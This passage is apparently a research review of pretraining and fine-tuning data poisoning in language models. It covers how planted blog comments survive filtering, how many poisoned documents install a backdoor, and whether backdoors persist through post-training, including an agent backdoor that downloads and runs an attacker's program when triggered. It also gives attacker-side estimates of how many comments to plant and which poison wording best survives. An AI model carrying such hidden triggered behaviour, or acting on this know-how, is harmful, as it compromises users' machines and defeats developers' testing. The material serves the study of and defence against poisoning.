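Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The filters would therefore have discarded most of these pages even without the poison, for example because they were in another language or too repetitive.

Rewriting planted comments didn't significantly improve their survival either. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived.

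Choosing better pages should help far more. Dolma 3's filters are public, so an attacker could check which pages already pass them and comment only on those. Most of the remaining loss would come from text extraction, and the number of comments needed could fall from 6,300 to several hundred. This is an untested inference from the published rates, and it applies only to developers whose filters are known or easy to guess.

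Other developers' filters may give quite different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a second measurement. It reproduced the filtering for three well-known text datasets and tested it on a sample of unfiltered web pages and on the output of tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. The others are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of computer-generated pages.

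| Share that survives filtering | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit text | 0.0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0.0–2.0% |

Suppose pages with comments survive as often as the average page, and extraction keeps 71.9% of comments for each dataset. An attacker would then need to place about 2,300 comments to get 250 into C4, 4,000 for FineWeb and 170,000 for DCLM. The DCLM figure is very rough because it rests on only about four pages, 0.2% of the sample. Even so, the range suggests checking HalfLife's 5.5% before applying it to another developer.

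Poison Fountain's text survives more often than ordinary web pages in two of the three cases, partly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. The filters weren't responding to its errors. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found errors in 68% of documents. The code passed the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code they had checked by hand, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. (This assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's training code came from such repositories.)

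Formatting affected survival much more than poisoning did. When researchers rebuilt one tarpit's pages, 91.9% survived FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% survived after they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. Poisoned examples from three published attacks survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean versions.

Filters catch poisoned text that looks strange. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes artificial texts that researchers optimised to plant a hidden behaviour, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Such a classifier is less likely to catch poisoned text written in ordinary sentences.

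Text extraction adds more uncertainty. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, applied the same filters to the output of three extractors. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Resiliparse, the extractor in HalfLife, is fairly permissive. In tests in *WCXB* (2026), it let through 22.8% of unwanted page clutter, compared with 6.6% for another extractor, Trafilatura. A stricter extractor might drop more comments, although Trafilatura includes them by default.

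Commercial developers may filter differently. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection used new subject-specific curation methods to preserve valuable scientific, mathematical and programming text. Developers may also start to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data, and developers who relax their filters because of this finding will let more planted text through.

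### Checks against real datasets

These estimates come from reproducing a developer's filtering, so it helps to compare them with a released dataset. Common Crawl had stored pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and about 3% of such pages passed Zhang and colleagues' version of FineWeb's filters. They then searched the parts of FineWeb built from two crawls that held 36 of the pages and found one, as a 3% survival rate predicts. Though it's only one page, it shows that machine-generated nonsense can get from a website into a published training set.

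Audits of propaganda sites are harder to interpret. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* searched NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset for pages from 306 domains linked to the pro-Russian Pravda network. It found 30 such pages per million in the high-quality part of the dataset and 2 per million in the low-quality part. But Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% of the network's pages in Common Crawl were hardcore propaganda, so much of what passed the quality filter may have been ordinary news.

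DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would complete a known article when given its opening. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, but the model reproduced none of the site's content. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, but the test can't establish this because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

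### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed advertisements almost never reach a text dataset, even though anyone with money can use them to put text on thousands of other people's sites. A site using an ad network leaves an empty slot on the page, and a script fills it when a visitor's browser loads the page. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. In its stored copies of 330,567 pages, the researchers found over a million ad slots, 93% of them empty placeholders, and no text advertisements.

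They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that does run scripts. Three quarters of the slots now held an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code, with nothing from advertisers.

The same technical detail has kept some real propaganda out of Common Crawl. DFRLab found that many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl had stored the pages without the article text. But the network's paid press releases were ordinary page text, and Llama 3.1 405B reproduced one almost word for word. Graf and colleagues left sponsored articles out of their study because the site's owner has to approve them, which makes them hard to place in large numbers. This might be less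 of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents.

### From an included comment to a changed model

Even if 250 comments reach the training data, they may not have the same effect as the 250 documents in the experiments. The experimenters wrote each of those documents as poison. A planted comment is 37.5 words at the bottom of a page about something else, so each page contains far less poison.

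If the effect depends more on the poison's share of all the text than on the number of poisoned documents, an attacker must place far more comments. The lowest share in Graf and colleagues' training experiments, which a later section covers, was 0.001% of tokens. In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, that would be about 59 million tokens, or roughly 1.2 million comments at 50 tokens each. At HalfLife's rates, an attacker would have to place about 30 million comments to get that many included.

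Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters, using about 300 pages for each of four kinds of attack. A small OpenAI model paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below combines their results with HalfLife's other rates, which they don't do. The calculation assumes the developer trains only on the rewritten pages.

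| Planted text | Still present after rewriting | Comments to place for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% | 9,700 |
| Trigger followed by an unsafe answer | 6.7% | 94,000 |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% | 530,000 |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding text | 1.0% | 630,000 |

Rewriting is a strong barrier to backdoors because a paraphrase usually drops an odd-looking trigger. The unsafe answers survived in 70% of cases, but without the trigger they no longer teach the model a hidden behaviour. Plain claims mostly survive, since a good paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so rewriting would do much less against an attacker who wants to promote a product or spread a falsehood.

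Developers can also have a model write new training text from scratch. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that when that model had been poisoned by the usual methods, less than 0.1% of its output contained the poison. The attacker doesn't control which questions the developer asks the model, so the poisoned topic rarely comes up.

### Filtering out user comments

Graf and colleagues propose three defences for developers but test none of them. The most direct is to remove comments during text extraction, or to filter them separately from the rest of the page. Trafilatura already has a setting to exclude comments. Removing comments would also discard genuine discussion, and an extractor may miss comment sections that don't use a common platform.

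Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If the two counts of comment pages are comparable, this would affect less than 1% of crawled pages, so the downside might be small. The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag those with new comments. This would catch a sudden campaign but also flag every page with an active discussion.

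Blocking known bad sources, which some developers already do, won't stop an attacker who plants text in comments on other people's blogs. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing every page from domains on public and custom lists of disinformation sites. That works against a propaganda network's own sites, but a planted comment shares the blog's domain, and blocking that domain would discard the blog too.

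Website owners can make it harder to plant text by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or moderating comments. WordPress runs so many of the pages with comments that stricter default settings could reduce the problem for every developer at once. Owners already have a reason to restrict comments, since spam annoys their readers, but nearly a quarter of the comment pages the researchers counted still let people post without an account.

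## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites pretraining attacks that poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of the data and whose effects survived post-training.

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, it gets harder as datasets grow. Chinchilla-optimal training, a common rule of thumb, uses about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). A model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. At 1,680 tokens per document, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 7,100 documents for the small model, 155,000 for the large one, and 3.5 million for a dataset the size of Olmo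 3's. On this view the largest models were fairly safe, because few attackers could place that much text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI.

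### The pretraining experiment

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

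The backdoor was supposed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model. More harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, often can't be measured reliably until the model has had further training.

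To score the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so random text scores very high. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

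One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough at any model size. With 250, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. The table shows these 250 documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens, as a share of each model's training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to poison 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
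| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while their share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, the attack would have required about 5,400 documents.

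One possible explanation is that more clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples, and the two effects cancel out. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text but not the model size. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in all three datasets, so dilution alone seems to matter little, at least over this fourfold range of dataset sizes.

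The "near-constant" finding is coarse because the researchers tried only three numbers of poisoned documents. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer. The graphs in Anthropic's account of the study show the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to fail after roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after 150 to 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest effect.

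The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment didn't measure how likely an attacker's documents are to be included. Much of each document was random tokens, which a quality filter would probably reject. Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty was always getting material into the dataset, and someone who can get one page in can make it longer.

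The length of planted comments also matters if the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents. In that case, matching 250 documents would take about 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each. At HalfLife's survival rates, an attacker would then have to place about 210,000 comments instead of 6,300. The experiment didn't vary document length separately from the number of documents, so its results don't show which figure is closer.

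### Order and density

Training large models from scratch for every variation would have been expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its saved checkpoints. They also changed the backdoor to one that made the model switch from English to German.

A model trains on one batch of examples at a time and updates its parameters after each. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often these batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). In a related set of runs, the overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

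Packing more poisoned examples into each batch raised the total number needed. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so ten poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than one in each of ten batches. This shouldn't hinder an attacker who plants pages on the web, because a few hundred documents among billions will mostly land in different batches. It could matter more for a supplier whose poisoned file the developer trains on all at once.

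They also tested whether the amount of clean text a model has already seen affects the attack. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on batches made entirely of poison. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held equal, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. The number of examples needed can therefore depend heavily on how the poison is arranged. Clean training afterwards gradually weakened the backdoor.

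### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to make a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and whether the attack worked again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, answered 96% of harmful questions when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. So the pattern isn't limited to gibberish. However, this attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder to reach than the web.

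They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Seventy examples would be 7% of the smallest dataset and 0.07% of the largest.

The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Poison worked best when shuffled among the clean examples. Poison at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed erased its effect. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. It failed if the rate declined during training, because the last updates were then very small.

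The researchers also searched for formulas that fit these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they found:

*attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^b)*

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. For any chosen success rate, b grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. The formula is more reliable for this trend than for the number itself, because it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, while the experiments needed at least 50. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, and their formula for Pythia's pretraining doesn't include the size of the dataset at all.

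### Other behaviours need other counts

In later experiments, the number of poisoned examples still mostly mattered more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varied widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train and attach to an existing model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed 15. This is consistent with the pretraining graphs, in which larger models seemed to learn a backdoor from slightly fewer examples.

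Teaching an agent (a model that can operate other software) to take a hidden action took far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

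The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines how well the attack works. Their test was less demanding than that of Souly and colleagues because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who can't watch the training would therefore want to use well over the minimum number of poisoned examples.

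The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour in at most 2% of tests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. This upper limit on the share doesn't matter for poisoning a web crawl, where clean text always outnumbers poisoned text, but it restricts how heavily someone can poison a small fine-tuning dataset.

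Adding 250 poisoned documents to the pretraining data failed to teach models a more complex behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run an attacker's command after the developer had turned them into agents. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test and counted the test as a success if any attempt contained the command. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000, it was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion model and 0.8% for the 4-billion model.

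This is hard to interpret as a failure to replicate because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training. The backdoor may never have formed, or later training may have removed it. Their documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, judging by the reported rates. By total text, their 2,500 documents are the closer match to the original 250, and even those rarely worked. The results for 50,000 documents come from one run per model size and vary too much to show whether the number of documents needed is constant.

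A third kind of behaviour is a general belief that needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, researchers planted comments favouring one company or product over another and measured how often the model preferred the one they had promoted. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001% of tokens increased that preference by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 points and 0.1% by 18.6 points. At a given rate, the effect before fine-tuning was roughly the same across model sizes. The experiment set the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned documents, so it doesn't show which of the two matters for beliefs.

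Dilution should plausibly matter more here because ordinary web pages discuss the same products and may contradict the planted comments, so more clean data means more counter-evidence. A rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean pages does little to teach the model that the trigger means nothing.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean fine-tuning data can even strengthen a backdoor. One of their experiments used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data. They told one copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers that contained no German for users with a particular name.

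A second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no ordinary ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and disappeared with all of them poisoned.

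Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so a model trained only on poisoned examples can't learn which of the two should prompt a German response. Clean examples of the same task without the name teach it to respond in German only when the name appears.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a second experiment, the planted answers were outdated bird names, which led the model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the persona in 77% of answers to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size, the figure was 8%.

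The same 5,000 poisoned examples were harmless in one dataset and effective in another, so predicting the outcome from their number or their share of the data also requires knowing what the clean data look like. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instructions weakened it. These results come from fine-tuning or a small image classifier and may not carry over to pretraining on web data. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

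### What theory predicts

A good theory would predict whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in datasets much larger than any tested so far. Two papers from September 2026 partly answer this question.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison damages a model's general quality. They trained pairs of models similar to Olmo, one poisoned and one clean, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

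*damage = C × (poison rate)^a*

The exponent *a* wasn't a whole number. In most simple theories it would be 2, because a small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters from their best values in proportion to the poison rate, and the loss near those values rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model behaves this way, so a fractional exponent must come from something less smooth.

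They found a possible source in a simplified model, a linear regression on data where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner caps the influence of extreme examples. A high cap preserves more of the useful information but also gives the poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on the poison rate. The resulting exponent takes one of two values, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer:

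- *a = q / (q + 2)* if the number of dimensions grows along with the number of examples
- *a = 2 − 2/q* if the examples vastly outnumber the dimensions

For q = 2, these give 0.5 and 1. In the first case, each dimension has so few clean examples that a single poisoned one can dominate it. In the second, each dimension has many clean examples, which dilute the poison. Simulations of the regression matched both predictions.

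The evidence from language models is weaker. The measured exponent drifted during training and was higher for larger models at a comparable point in training. The researchers can reproduce this kind of law if they assume that limited training time acts like the cap in their regression and that the relevant quantities have similar extremes. They found numerical support for the second assumption in a 168-million-parameter model.

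Halder and colleagues measured general damage, not backdoors, so their results neither support nor contradict a constant count. They do suggest that the older view still applies to general damage. If 250 poisoned documents go into a dataset 22 times as large, the poison rate falls 22-fold. With everything else equal, the general damage would fall about 5-fold for an exponent of 0.5 and 22-fold for an exponent of 1. Someone who wants to make a model worse overall therefore has to add poison in proportion to the size of the dataset. The first case in the regression loosely resembles a rare trigger because almost no clean data compete with the poison in either, though the researchers don't make this comparison.

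*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies backdoors in a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. When a smaller fraction of the training data is poisoned, the trigger must be stronger, meaning it must shift the input further. If the model can only combine fixed features of the input, cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn new features, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong, because the model develops a detector for it. Tests on three sets of small images matched these predictions.

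They present this as a possible mechanism for the constant count, but it is only a partial explanation. In their equations, a trigger of fixed strength still needs a fixed *fraction* of the data. Between the smallest and largest models in the table above, the trigger would have to become about twice as strong to compensate for the dilution, yet Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory shows why dilution might hinder an attacker less than expected, but not that it has no effect. Its experiments also used poisoned fractions of 1% or more, hundreds or thousands of times higher than the shares in that table.

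### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, announced that the 250-document result holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this only up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 23 times as much text, so applying the result to it means extrapolating by about the same factor as separates the smallest model tested from the largest. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, poisoning one token in 14 million would install the backdoor.

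Developers also often train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The study tested at most 40, and only for its two smaller model sizes, whereas a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's data would get about 450. Results at half and double the data suggest that the extra data might not matter much, but a fourfold range is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a twentyfold increase.

Model size and the complexity of the behaviour may also interact. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a result about gibberish in fairly small models doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The failures at 250 documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments justify the caution about harmful behaviours, though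 their larger models were more vulnerable than their smaller ones at a poison rate of 0.1%.

Souly and colleagues also argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same. This is reasonable if developers get their extra data by crawling more of the open web, but less convincing if they repeat their best documents, license private collections or generate text with other models, since none of these gives an outsider many new places to plant text.

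## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

After pretraining a model on poisoned web text, a developer post-trains it before release, and post-training changes how the model responds to almost everything. If it also removes the planted behaviour, poisoning the web is not a feasible way to attack the released model, however easily the text gets into the dataset.

### The first test on chatbots

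*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (ICLR 2025) was the first study to follow poison from pretraining to a finished chatbot. The researchers used an open model design to train models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data the design's original developers had used. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

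The researchers tested four behaviours separately, each with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the confidential text in its prompt | Yes | Persisted, and in larger models leaked more than a hand-written extraction prompt did |
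| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring one product over another, or a false factual comparison over a true one | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

The failure in the third row is weak evidence about the effect of post-training, because the models never learned to answer harmful requests coherently, even before safety training. The trigger mostly garbled their text. A more capable model or more poisoned data might have produced a different result.

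The researchers tested lower poison rates only for the gibberish behaviour. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens. So post-training doesn't reliably remove planted behaviours. But all four behaviours involve only producing text, and a company that connects a model to its own systems would worry more about the actions the model takes.

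### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the most complete test so far. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 100 billion tokens of the FineWeb dataset. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out a user's requests by running commands. The post-training was clean and had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

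The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time after the model's release, so the same backdoor would give lasting control over the victim's machine.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The second was a type of file path that already exists on the target's machines, so the user's own request supplies it. Backdoors normally require the attacker to have later access to the product's inputs, but the second kind does not, which matters for the window of opportunity.

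At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the finished agents behaved as follows. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Prompts where at least one of 32 attempts succeeded | Single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
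| Naturally occurring path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Naturally occurring path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Planted rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Planted rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Planted rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works. The researchers justify this measure on the grounds that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a widely used product. For an attacker who gets one chance at one victim, the right measure is the single-attempt success rate, which is 50.9% for the natural trigger and 1.8% for the rare string.

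The two measures together also show that success depends heavily on the prompt. Only 10.5% of triggered prompts succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, whereas around 40% would have done so if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt. Most prompts with the rare string never set off the backdoor in 32 attempts, while the others set it off in about one attempt in six. An attacker whose request has already failed several times would therefore gain more from trying a different request than from repeating it.

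Post-training made the backdoor more active. Immediately after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the natural trigger, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and DPO and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. This is probably because a pretrained model hasn't yet been trained to act as an agent. Fine-tuning taught it the task format, and it then applied what it had learned from the poisoned data. A developer who tests the pretrained model and finds little could therefore still end up with a compromised agent.

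The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. The results above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact about the world. The researchers also tried imitation transcripts of an agent misbehaving, as in the earlier chatbot study. With transcripts, the largest model's success rate was 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than a belief. This is bad for developers, because the poison that survives better is ordinary prose, which is harder to filter out than a transcript with recognisable labels. The weak results from transcripts in earlier studies may also understate the risk.

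With the smaller numbers of poisoned documents covered in the previous section, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model almost stopped working. The lowest poison rate with any effect was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the rare string made the agent run the command in only 0.07% of single attempts, though the agent never ran it without the string. The lowest rate the team tried, 0.00005% or about 50,000 tokens, had no effect.

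### What ordinary tests showed

None of the usual tests revealed which agents were poisoned. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without. After all post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

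The agents also almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger. On an ordinary set of 300 command-line tasks, no post-trained agent produced it. On copies of the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, the agents produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models given the triggers never produced it, so the poison was the cause.

The experiment still differs from commercial training in ways that could affect survival. Reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, whereas frontier developers now put far more effort into that stage. There was no midtraining, and nobody knows whether it would weaken the poison. The planted behaviour was also a fixed command that the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor would be as durable if it had to adapt, for example by writing a subtle flaw into whatever program the agent is editing.

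### Why another study found the opposite trend

Larger models were more vulnerable in the main agent experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports nearly the reverse. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, and then measured the preference again. The table shows how much more often models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% favoured the promoted company than clean models did.

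| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning (percentage points) | After fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The amount of poison doesn't explain the decline. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it kept less of the preference. For the largest model, raising the poison rate from 0.001% to 0.1% increased the bias remaining by the end only from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

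The most plausible explanation is the kind of behaviour that was planted. A rare trigger appears in neither clean web pages nor clean fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning leaves the backdoor largely intact. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes broadly, even if none of the examples mentions the two companies.

This can't be the full explanation, because the earlier chatbot study also planted product preferences, and they survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. That study spread its poison over many pairs of products, so at the same poisoning rate each pair received less than in Graf and colleagues' experiments. It also used different post-training data, and some fine-tuning datasets may be better at removing preferences than others.

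The two measures also test different abilities. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to two versions of an answer with the company names swapped, and even a very weak model can supply those probabilities. Hu and colleagues required the agent to recognise the trigger in an unfamiliar request and write a working command. Larger models are better at this, so their success rate would probably rise with size even if fine-tuning weakened the backdoor equally in all of them. Similarly, in the chatbot study, the only attack that clearly worked better in larger models was repeating the prompt, which depends on following instructions well. The agents' single-attempt success rates also rise with size, so counting the best of 32 attempts did not create the trend.

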